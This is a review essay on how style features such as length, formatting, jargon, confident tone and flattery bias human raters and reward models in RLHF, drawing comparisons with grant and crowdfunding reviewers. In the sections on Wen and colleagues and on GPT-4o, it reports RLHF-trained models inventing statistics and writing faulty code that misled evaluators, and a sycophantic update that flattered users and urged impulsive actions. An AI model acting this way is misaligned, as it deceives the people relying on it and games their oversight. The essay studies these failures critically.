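| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

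The reward models' average disagreement with raters fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed. Only vagueness and jargon showed a clear improvement in agreement. For length, the majority verdicts are so noisy that even a reward model that predicted average preferences perfectly would often disagree with them. The models' preference for structure already matched the raters', so penalising structure moved the models away from human preferences. The method can only reduce the credit a feature gets, and someone has to decide beforehand that the feature deserves less.

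The improvements may also be smaller on ordinary text. GPT-4o added the features to both the training examples and the test pairs, using many of the same instructions, so the reward models may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's way of writing jargon. Correcting for length can also make reward models worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues on two methods that weakened the link between length and reward. Both made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on questions where people preferred the longer answer.

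## What training does with a preference for style

Developers use a reward model's scores to pick the highest-scoring of many answers, or to train a language model to write answers like those. Both methods favour the highest scores, so a weak preference for style can have a large effect on what users read. The size of the effect depends on how well the raters could judge quality.

### How choosing the best answer enlarges a small preference

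Suppose a reward model has learned the raters' average preferences exactly and scores each answer as

$$\text{reward} = a \times \text{quality} + 0.174 \times \text{style}$$

Quality and style are measured in standard deviations from the average answer. Each follows a standard normal distribution, and the two are unrelated. If two answers are equally good, the one with style one standard deviation higher has an advantage of 0.174 in the Bradley–Terry model. This raises its odds of winning by 19%, so it wins 54% of the votes.

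The number $a$ describes how well raters detect quality. If $a$ is 1, an answer that is one unit better than an equally stylish rival wins 73% of the votes. If $a$ is 0.2, it wins only 55%.

Now suppose a developer generates 64 answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest reward. The highest of 64 random draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. The chosen answer's expected style, in units above average, is

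$$2.34 \times \frac{0.174}{\sqrt{a^2 + 0.174^2}}$$

The fraction is the correlation between style and reward, which is 0.17 when $a$ is 1 and 0.66 when $a$ is 0.2. The table gives results for 64 or fewer answers.

| Answers to choose from | Extra quality, $a = 1$ | Extra style, $a = 1$ | Extra quality, $a = 0.2$ | Extra style, $a = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 1.40 | 0.24 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
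| 64 | 2.31 | 0.40 | 1.77 | 1.54 |

If raters judge quality well, the highest-scoring of 64 answers has about 0.4 units of extra style, which few readers would notice. If they judge it poorly, that answer has about 1.5 units, more than roughly 93% of the answers the model would normally write. The raters like style equally in both cases, but when they barely respond to quality, good answers don't score much higher than bad ones, so the ranking depends more on style.

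The preference also lowers the quality of the selected answer. Without a style term, the reward model would select an answer with 2.34 units of extra quality whatever the value of $a$. Adding the style term reduces that gain by less than 0.04 units when raters judge quality well and by 0.57 units when they don't.

The figure of 0.174 comes from the 19% higher odds for bold text on compar:IA, and nobody knows how much of that association the bold text caused. The illustration also treats style as unrelated to quality. If headings and lists make an answer easier to use, some of the extra 1.5 units is a real improvement.

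Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models can exaggerate or misrepresent what raters like. The illustration doesn't depend on such errors, because its reward model matches the average rater exactly.

### Longer answers in early RLHF

Reinforcement learning changes the model gradually instead of picking one answer from a batch, and developers usually limit how far the model can move. They train it to maximise

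$$\text{reward} - \lambda \times \text{distance from the starting model}$$

The distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) grows as the model becomes more likely to write text the starting model would rarely write. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the two models closer together.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used this method to train versions of Llama 7B, a small model even then, on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to general questions. Stack uses votes on a technical question-and-answer site. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, one under instructions meant to make it worse, so no human chose between them.

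Training made the answers longer in all three cases. On WebGPT, the average rose from 100 tokens to 230. To find out how much of the increase in reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into groups of similar length and compared rewards before and after training within each group. They attributed any increase within the groups to other improvements.

They also trained models without a learned reward model. The reward depended only on how close an answer came to a target length, which they set above the starting model's average. Language model judges then compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's.

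| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and learned reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of reward gain due to longer answers | 98% | 47% | 73% |
| Win rate after training on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Of the three datasets, WebGPT has the weakest preference for length but the strongest correlation between length and reward. Its reward model was also the least accurate, predicting people's choices only 61.5% of the time, compared with 70% on Stack and 80% on RLCD. This is what we would expect from the illustration when the signal about quality is weak, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to establish the reason.

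The 98% is less precise than it sounds. It comes from comparing answers within groups of similar length, and few WebGPT answers from before training were similar in length to those from after. When Singhal and colleagues used a larger $\lambda$, which kept the average at 120 tokens, length still accounted for about 85% of the gain. These percentages don't measure contamination, because a longer answer may be more informative.

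Training on the length-only reward must have changed something besides length that the AI judges liked. When Singhal and colleagues generated eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, the chosen answers won only 48% of the time on WebGPT, even though they averaged 141 tokens and the length-trained model's answers averaged 118. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged repetition and padding, so the model had to find more to say.

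Balancing the data by length had mixed results. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until, for any given difference in length, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. On Stack, the model trained on the balanced data wrote shorter answers than the starting model and beat the model trained the usual way 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

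Singhal and colleagues also looked at which pairs the reward models learned. On most pairs, the models never became confident about either answer. Raters had preferred the longer answer in most of the pairs the models confidently got right, and the shorter answer in most of those they confidently got wrong. The models learned the preference for length more easily than whatever else had influenced the raters.

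### A few hundred biased examples

A reward model may need only a few examples to learn a feature that is easy to detect. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed every answer containing bold text or lists from a set of preference data. They then added a small number of pairs in which the formatted answer always won, and trained a reward model on the mixture. For each kind of formatting, they tested the model on 200 pairs of answers that differed only in that formatting.

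| Biased pairs added | How often the reward model preferred bold text | How often it preferred lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset had at most about 72,000 pairs, so 0.7% of it is at most about 500 pairs. Around 100 pairs were enough to produce a clear preference for lists.

Real preference data are harder to bias than this. Zhang and colleagues had removed all other evidence about formatting, so the reward model could learn about it only from the added pairs, which were all biased in the same direction. In an arena, formatted answers appear in a large share of comparisons and often lose, so a few hundred careless votes for lists would have to compete with thousands of other votes. Also, as with jargon, a high win rate could come from a tiny bonus in the score.

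Zhang and colleagues then used their reward models to train language models. In one method, the language model wrote five answers to each question, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusted the language model to make the best more likely and the worst less likely. The starting model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, already used a lot of bold text and lists. It used more after training with any of the reward models, including the one trained on data with no formatting.

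Formatting increased more when training took place in rounds, with the reward model scoring new answers from the updated language model each time. After one round on 20,000 questions, the language model used about as much formatting as one trained in a single pass on 60,000, and further rounds added more. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which scores new answers throughout training, also produced more formatting than the single pass. An updated model keeps producing answers with more bold text for the reward model to favour than a fixed set of answers contains.

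Deleting formatted answers from the data is a poor remedy, since it removed 57% of the pairs and lowered the reward model's accuracy on difficult chat questions from 71.4% to 64.4%. Zhang and colleagues did better with a reward model that gives separate scores for quality and formatting. Training penalizes the model when its quality score rises or falls with the amount of formatting. The model's preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5% and its preference for lists from 92.5% to 53%, while accuracy stayed about the same or improved.

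A target of 50% is right only if formatting should not matter. That is questionable for lists, since most raters chose the structured version when Bharadwaj and colleagues kept the content roughly the same. Corrections can also miss features they weren't designed to cover. Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model that other researchers had corrected for several biases, but not for formatting. The correction had lowered the model's preference for bold text but raised its preference for lists from 68.5% to 84%.

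### Larger reward models rely less on length

Length and formatting are easy for a reward model to learn, but a model with more capacity and data can go on to learn harder things. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of up to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users vote answers up or down.

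Early in training, a model was right 82% of the time when the longer answer had more votes, but only 57% of the time when the shorter one did. As training continued, the first figure stayed about the same and the second rose steadily. The model seems to have learned first that longer answers usually have more votes, and then gradually learned the exceptions.

The models' choices always correlated more strongly with length than the human votes did, though the correlation tended to fall with more data and larger models. Some of this gap would exist even with a perfect reward model, because it would turn a slight human preference into a consistent one. The decline is more informative because it suggests the larger models had learned other features that predicted votes.

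The change affected which answers the models selected. When Wang and colleagues had them pick the best of 256 answers from another language model, they picked shorter answers as training continued, and the 72-billion-parameter model chose shorter ones than the 7-billion-parameter model did.

Developers could easily miss this improvement. On a test made from Chatbot Arena votes, the reward models did not score higher with more training, and the largest did no better than the medium-sized one. A reward model that gives less weight to length will match fewer of the votes that favoured longer answers, which lowers its score on this test. When Wang and colleagues applied style control to the test, the largest model scored highest, but more training data still didn't help, and they could not explain why. Style control made little difference when the models were tested on trained annotators' judgements.

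Stack Exchange voters often know the subject and can see comments that point out mistakes, so their votes may have a high $a$ in the illustration. More of these votes give a reward model something better than length to learn from, but it isn't clear that more votes from people who can't judge the answers would.

### Wrong answers that people believe

A longer or more heavily formatted answer is easy to notice, but training could do more harm if it made mistakes harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens by asking people to judge answers a model gave before and after RLHF.

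In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could see the passage but had only three minutes, far less than they needed to read its roughly 5,000 tokens. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests.

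For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on Chatbot Arena votes and another on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, the reward depended on whether the program passed two simple tests, which imitated how the students checked programs. The last two columns of the table cover questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Change in how often evaluators approved answers | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
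|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The proportion of correct answers barely changed in any of the three settings, so the extra approval was undeserved. With the reward model trained on judgements of arguments, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They weren't trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF.

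Training changed the content of the model's answers as well as their presentation. Before training, the model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and it invented evidence that sounded more relevant, including statistics. Its faulty programs were harder to read and tended to pass the few tests that students wrote. Invented statistics and a confident tone both worked on readers because nobody had time to check.

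Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) and found that the reading experiment gave the model little chance to learn to answer correctly. The code cut each passage off after a few hundred tokens, and GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage, so they scored each argument on how it sounded, which is close to setting $a$ to zero in the illustration. With $a$ at zero, the highest-scoring of 64 answers would have 2.34 units of extra style and no extra quality.

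When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They then corrected one of the three settings, the reading task with the reward model trained on arena votes. They gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

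To separate the effect of the missing text from that of the newer model, they cut the text again and kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage explains most of the improvement. But in the original setup accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, and this time it didn't, so the fall depended on the older model or the way it was prompted as well as on the missing text.

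According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team said it limited the information intentionally, because human judges often can't see or check everything either. This defence has some merit, since arena voters do judge answers about documents they haven't read. But the original paper doesn't mention the cuts and presents the setup as ordinary RLHF. Few developers would knowingly train a model to answer questions about a text that neither it nor the reward model could read.

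Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study, so it remains true that people approved more of the wrong answers from the models that Wen and colleagues trained. These results are good evidence of what can happen when the reward doesn't depend on the truth, but much weaker evidence about RLHF when the model and the reward model have the relevant information. The corrected model was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody has tested whether people find those mistakes more convincing than the ones it made before training.

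The programming result is better supported, but still uncertain. The experiment's code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense programs that students found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain a model for that task, so the effect of these limits is unknown.

### The Llama 4 version on LMArena

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model, but people could download only a different version. LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons and changing its rules. It said in a statement, which Willison quotes, that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customised.

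According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version's answers in the published comparisons were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoji. It ranked second, or fifth with style control. The standard version, which LMArena added a few days later, ranked 32nd.

The drop from second to 32nd is weak evidence of how far style can lift a model, because standard style control accounts for only three of those places. The rest may come from tone and emoji, which it didn't measure, or from differences in the substance of the answers. Ranks also exaggerate the gap, because many models had nearly equal scores.

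Meta didn't explain in its announcement how it made the experimental version. It may have trained the model on preference data, or rewarded a chatty style that its staff expected voters to like. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, said the uneven quality users reported came from early problems with running the models, and denied that Meta had trained on test sets. But in January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder reports in *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. His account supports the claim that Meta chose a version to suit the arena, but it doesn't show which features won the votes.

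### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

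The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably increased the sycophancy, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

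This is the clearest case of a developer blaming user feedback for a fault in a released model, but OpenAI calls the explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and added more recent data, and OpenAI published no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs-up signal from the effects of these other changes. The fault also went beyond matters of presentation like a warm tone, because telling someone that an impulsive decision is a good idea is bad advice.

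OpenAI's standard tests before the release looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and several were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision. The trial measured success partly by the same thumbs-up clicks that the new reward used, so if users clicked thumbs-up more often for agreeable answers, a more agreeable model would have scored better in the trial too.

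## Which effects carry over to human feedback on AI

Training can enlarge a small preference for style, so raters' initial preferences matter. Studies of proposals suggest several such preferences, but their judges were backers, investors and grant reviewers. These judges' habits are more likely to carry over to people who rate AI answers if both groups judge under similar conditions.

### Experts and crowds

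Many raters of AI answers have no special knowledge of the subject, but they may not be more easily impressed by weak work than experts are. In *Wisdom or Madness?*, Mollick and Nanda (2016) compared a panel of national experts with the public on theatre projects from the largest crowdfunding site. They found significant agreement, and when the two groups disagreed, the crowd was usually willing to fund a project that the experts might have rejected. Projects that only the crowd chose turned out no differently, on any measure in the study, from projects that both groups chose.

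*Distant Search, but Local Implementation?* (Wimbauer, Figge and Haeussler, 2019) cites earlier studies which found that crowds, unlike experts, tend to favour ideas that come with pictures or simple writing. The paper's own study covers 869 ideas from a German car maker's contests in 2010, and the crowd there may also have responded to presentation. Its favourites were still more novel than the company's. Eight years later, a considerable proportion of the ideas that the company had put into practice were ones that the crowd had favoured but the company's evaluators had not. Adopting an idea doesn't prove it was good, but a crowd can apparently be swayed by pictures and still pick worthwhile ideas.

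Theatre is easy for a crowd to judge, because pleasing the public is much of a play's purpose. The same is true of a joke that someone requests from a chatbot, but not of an answer to a question about tax law, which can please everyone and be wrong.

Experts don't reliably agree on merit either. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) replicated the NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. The reviewers did not agree on the applications' quality in either their scores or their written critiques. They also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score.

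The applications were unusually hard to tell apart, though. Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* reports that the NIH had funded all of them, some immediately and the rest after revision. Reviewers may find it much easier to recognise a weak application. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed 81% to 82% of the time on whether a poorer application deserved funding, but only 33% to 35% of the time on the top-scoring ones. Pairs with more expertise did not agree more often.

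Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, found something similar in 89,284 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Reviewers the funders had picked for their subject knowledge disagreed with each other about 15% more than other reviewers did. In-depth reviews reduced disagreement by about 6%. The funders assigned the applications, so the specialists may have received ones that were harder to judge.

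*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, on an EU research programme, reports very high agreement among its reviewers and suggests that the high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason. In the NIH result, good applications went with low agreement. Both results can hold, because reviewers can agree that nearly every proposal deserves a high score and still disagree about which is best. An arena voter has the harder task of choosing the better answer, because two modern models will often both give decent ones.

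### Errors that average out and tastes that don't

Low agreement doesn't reveal whether presentation swayed anyone. It does affect how much a small shared preference matters. Suppose each judge's score is the sum of the text's quality $q$, a liking for its style $b$ that all the judges share, and a random error $e$. The average of $n$ scores is

$$\bar{s} = q + b + \frac{e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_n}{n}$$

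More judges make the last term smaller, but they leave $b$ as it was.

Grant panels are small, and their scores are unreliable. Hesselberg and colleagues estimated that differences between applications accounted for 18% to 29% of the variation in individual scores, depending on the funder. To raise that share to 75% for the average score, a common standard for good reliability, three of the funders would need 8, 9 and 14 reviewers per application, but they used fewer than five. More reviewers would make the scores more repeatable, but if every reviewer liked polished writing, the average score would still favour it.

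When reviewers talk to each other, one reviewer's error can also spread to the rest. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. Alpha was 0.08 for individual reviewers. After panels discussed the applications, it rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between them, so members of the same panel came to agree with each other but not with other panels. Arena voters usually vote alone, so one persuasive person can't mislead the rest.

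Individual votes on AI answers are noisy too. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants came back after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. If a person picks their usual favourite in a pair with probability $p$, two choices will match with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

This equals 0.68 when $p$ is 0.8. So if all the pairs were alike, these people would have gone against their own usual preference about one time in five. The researchers tested their models only on pairs where someone had called one answer "much better", because people repeated those choices more reliably. That removes a lot of noise, but it would keep choices based on a strong liking for lists as readily as choices based on a strong liking for correct facts.

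A shared taste too weak to matter on a grant panel can matter a great deal in preference data, because an arena can collect enough votes to make it visible. On compar:IA, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning after adjustment for the other features, or 52.6% of the votes in an otherwise even match. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 votes, which would hide that advantage, but only about 1 point with 10,000 votes, so the advantage would affect the ranking.

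### Time and money

Some paid raters have a reasonable amount of time for each judgment. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took about seven minutes to compare two long answers to a deliberately difficult question. Asking them to also mark the passages they liked and disliked added only 9% to that time. *JudgmentBench* (2026) valued some of its professionals' time at $1,000 an hour and encouraged annotators to spend no more than 20 minutes on an evaluation. They averaged just under five minutes, spending about 242 hours on roughly 3,000 evaluations. At the cheaper end, Bharadwaj and colleagues paid $1 for a task they expected to take three or four minutes.

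Seven minutes is enough to read two long answers but not to check everything in them. Commercial work can be more hurried. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* quotes a Guardian report about a woman who rated AI output for Google through a contractor and had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union-backed report on US data workers, covers time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training. Better-paid work attracts people with more relevant knowledge. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), these workers include corporate professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and people who also work full-time elsewhere.

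Having raters work more slowly might not help much. Kornish and Jones found no clear sign that hurried or tired raters were more impressed by length. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators used all the time they had and still approved more wrong answers from the model after RLHF.

Higher stakes don't seem to prevent this either. Prosper lenders, Hu and Ma's investors and Wen and colleagues' evaluators all had money at stake, and persuasion still seemed to work on them. Money gives people a reason to try harder, but that helps little if they can't check the content. None of these studies varied the stakes, so the judges might have done worse with no money at stake.

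Schwartz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* that the news site 404 Media found several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Nobody has reported how common this is or whether it involved comparing answers. If it did, some preferences recorded as human would be a chatbot's. That would matter most for flattery, because the AI judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favored it much more than people did.

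### Reading two answers side by side

NIH reviewers score applications against a fixed scale, but arena voters see two answers side by side. Termignon and colleagues say this makes differences between models, including stylistic ones, more noticeable than in separate conversations. Schwarz's work on fluency supports this, since ease of reading has more influence when people see easy and difficult items in turn.

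Comparison can also help raters judge substance. A reader who sees one answer about a tax deadline may accept it, but if a second answer gives a different date, the reader knows that at least one is wrong. Such conflicts are hard to find in two long texts. *DxHF* (2025) argues that comparing long passages is mentally hard and leads raters to overlook things and judge with bias. It proposes an interface that breaks each answer into claims and links similar claims in the two answers, so that raters can see where the answers differ.

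*Users as Annotators* (2025) suggests that people may read long, detailed answers less attentively and pay more attention when an answer is clearly right or wrong. The paper doesn't test this. If it is true, layout could have the most influence on long answers, which also have the most content to get wrong.

### Asking the question without learning the answer

Unlike backers and reviewers, arena voters usually wrote the request themselves. Termignon and colleagues report that people on compar:IA use the site's suggested prompts for less than 6% of queries. Someone who asked for a short, informal email can see at once that an answer is too long and stiff. People judging answers to someone else's request may struggle even to follow the material. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) had an experienced annotator and a specialist in code and mathematics check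 whether revised AI answers had improved. The two checkers marked some examples as unfamiliar and couldn't guarantee that the revisions had introduced no new faults.

Writing the question doesn't mean knowing the answer, and people often ask precisely because they don't. They then vote within minutes. A Kickstarter backer eventually finds out whether the product arrives, and someone who backs many projects might learn that slick videos are a poor guide. A person who votes for a confident answer about medication may never discover that it was wrong, so nothing teaches them to be warier of confident answers. (Programming is a partial exception, because a user can often run the code before voting.)

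Raters seem to prefer more correct answers when they have the facts in front of them. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), eight people compared 96 pairs of conversations with the source material available. They had a preference in 57 pairs, and in 41 of those (72%, compared with 50% for guessing) they chose the answer that an AI judge had scored as more correct. The sample is small, and the AI judge can be wrong.

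So voters should be better at judging whether an answer suits their purpose than whether it is true. Presentation is therefore a bigger worry when it affects how credible an answer seems than when it affects how pleasant the answer is to use.

### Nine effects compared

In the table, "shown" means that researchers have found the preference in votes or other preference data, not that raters were wrong to have it.

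| Presentation | Evidence from proposals | Evidence from AI answers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Padding slightly raises creativity ratings | Longer answers win votes, but usually lose when the content is about the same | Shown for longer answers; unlikely for padding |
| Bold text and lists | Little, beyond a liking for pictures | Formatted answers win, even when the content is about the same | Shown |
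| Confident wording | Larger grants go with more certain wording | Uncertain answers often lose, and raters notice fewer errors in authoritative ones | Shown, with exceptions on contested topics |
| Promotional or optimistic tone | Promotional words and enthusiastic pitches go with funding | Optimism wins in some data, criticism in other data | Shown for optimism; self-praise plausible but untested |
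| Broad or vague wording | Broad words go with better grant scores | Specific answers usually win | Unlikely for vagueness; broad words untested |
| Technical complexity | Results conflict | Jargon usually loses when it adds nothing | Unlikely for general raters; plausible but untested for specialists |
| Grammatical polish | Spelling mistakes go with less funding | No direct test | Unlikely between modern models in English |
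| Framing that appeals to the judge | Microlenders favour accounts about helping others | Flattery had little effect on raters who hadn't asked the question | Plausible but untested |
| Cues to the author's standing | Ideas score higher after a contributor's status rises | Arenas hide names, but citations win votes | Unlikely for names; shown for citations |

### Length and layout

Padding helped product ideas a little and hurt AI answers, probably because Kornish and Jones's raters were scoring creativity, while people who ask a chatbot a question want the answer. Padding might also help when people ask a chatbot for creative ideas, but nobody has tested that.

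In an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations raised people's trust, so padding an answer with explanation could also help it. Whether longer explanations also win votes is still unknown.

The evidence that bold text and lists sway raters is stronger for AI answers than for proposals, so we don't need to infer this effect from proposals. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked raters in their experiment to "pay close attention to the content and formatting", which could have led the raters to reward tidy formatting more than they otherwise would. But arena voters get no such instructions and also favour formatted answers.

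### Confidence and optimism

The grant studies add little here because differences between the projects could easily explain the link between certain wording and larger grants. Hosking and colleagues changed the tone deliberately, by asking models to sound authoritative, and found that raters overlooked the models' errors.

People don't always prefer confident answers. Movva and colleagues found that asserting definitive opinions lowered an answer's chance of winning by 8 percentage points in PRISM, where people discussed subjects like abortion and religion, but raised it by 8 points on Reddit. Raters may want certainty about facts and advice but not about morality, which would make the preference strongest where a confident mistake does the most damage.

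The effect of optimism depends just as much on context. On Community Alignment, raters preferred optimistic answers and marked down critical ones, while Reddit users preferred answers that were critical and emphasised bad consequences. Unlike the raters, Reddit users often vote on answers to someone else's problem, and blunt advice may be easier to appreciate when it is for another person.

Promotional language in grant applications differs from optimism. An applicant who writes "unprecedented" is praising their own plan. A chatbot usually has no plan of its own to praise, though it can call its code "robust" or its summary "comprehensive". Researchers could easily test the effect of such words by adding and removing them, but no one seems to have done so. Hu and Ma's evidence on founders' voices applies even less directly, though it may be relevant to AI systems that speak.

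### Broad, vague and technical wording

Two studies that seem to conflict on whether raters will reward vague AI answers measured different things. Kolev and colleagues found that reviewers for the Gates Foundation gave better scores to proposals with broad words. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the vague version won only about 15% of the time.

"Detection" counts as a broad word because proposals on many subjects use it, but a plan to detect malaria with a particular dye is specific. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested something closer to shallowness. They had GPT-4o write one response that mentioned many aspects of a topic without enough detail, and a second of similar length that went deeper into the most relevant aspect. Readers were therefore choosing between responses that contained different information.

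The judges also differed. Gates reviewers came from many fields, while the three researchers who judged the vague AI answers were reading about their own field, language processing. They chose scientific questions because preferring vague answers to such questions would be a clear flaw. An ordinary user may miss gaps in a shallow answer that a specialist sees immediately.

Even so, ordinary raters don't seem to like vagueness much. On Community Alignment, answers that gave practical steps instead of abstract advice about mindset were 17 points more likely to win. Reddit users, by contrast, preferred anecdotes or encouragement to practical guidance by 10 points, though an anecdote can be very specific. So training on people's votes is unlikely to make models vague.

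Reward models, by contrast, chose the vague version about 61% of the time. In the example Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the vague answer covers eight labelled topics, from "Objective and Significance" to "Prospective Trajectories". Reward models strongly favour structured answers, so they may have chosen this one for its labels. If the example is typical, the preference for structure explains part of the apparent preference for vagueness.

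Raters' dislike of jargon may also depend on whether they know the terms. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked GPT-4o to use specialist terms that would suit "a technically proficient audience", then showed the text to a general pool of online raters, who disliked it. The European grant reviewers who gave higher scores to proposals with more jargon were reading about their own field. Specialists who rate AI answers might respond as those reviewers did, but testing this would require repeating the experiment with raters who know the terms.

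### Grammar that no longer varies

Kickstarter pitches with even one spelling mistake had much lower odds of success. A spelling mistake might well put people off an AI answer too, but modern models rarely misspell English words, so spelling will seldom decide which of two answers a rater prefers. Movva and colleagues make the more general point that preference data can measure a taste for a feature only when the two answers differ in it.

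This won't be true of every dataset. Termignon and colleagues note that models can be less fluent, or use the wrong level of formality, in languages that are rare in their training data. French made up 0.16% of the training text of Llama 2, an older model. The team is now extending the arena to other languages, starting with Danish. Awkward grammar may still separate good models from bad ones in Danish, and voting against it would be a fair judgement of the product. Data from Reddit and Stack Exchange are another exception, because people wrote the answers and some contain spelling mistakes.

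### Appealing to the person who votes

Many Kiva lenders were presumably on the site to help others, and lenders responded to accounts that presented a loan as a way to do that. An AI answer can appeal to a voter more directly by agreeing with an opinion in the question or praising the person who asked it.

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that raters chose the flattering version about half the time, so the flattery had no apparent effect. It was mild, because the instructions told GPT-4o not to be "over the top", and it was addressed to somebody else. The result may not apply to stronger flattery or to flattery of the raters themselves. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o makes it plausible that users reward agreement, but OpenAI changed several things at once. A better test would ask people for their own opinions and then show each person two answers with the same information, one of which agrees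 with that person more warmly.

Agreeing with someone can also change what an answer says. If an answer opens with "good question" but still corrects the user, only its presentation is flattering. Votes for an answer that leaves out the correction would be a more serious problem, because the substance has changed.

### Names and citations

Ye and Koh found that a contributor's ideas scored higher right after a contest site raised the contributor's status. Arena voters can't respond to a model's reputation in the same way, because they learn its name only after voting. Some regular users may recognise a model by its habits, but that takes effort and a good memory. When a chatbot shows users two of its own answers and asks which they prefer, as in *Users as Annotators*, both answers come from the same brand, so its reputation can't favour either one.

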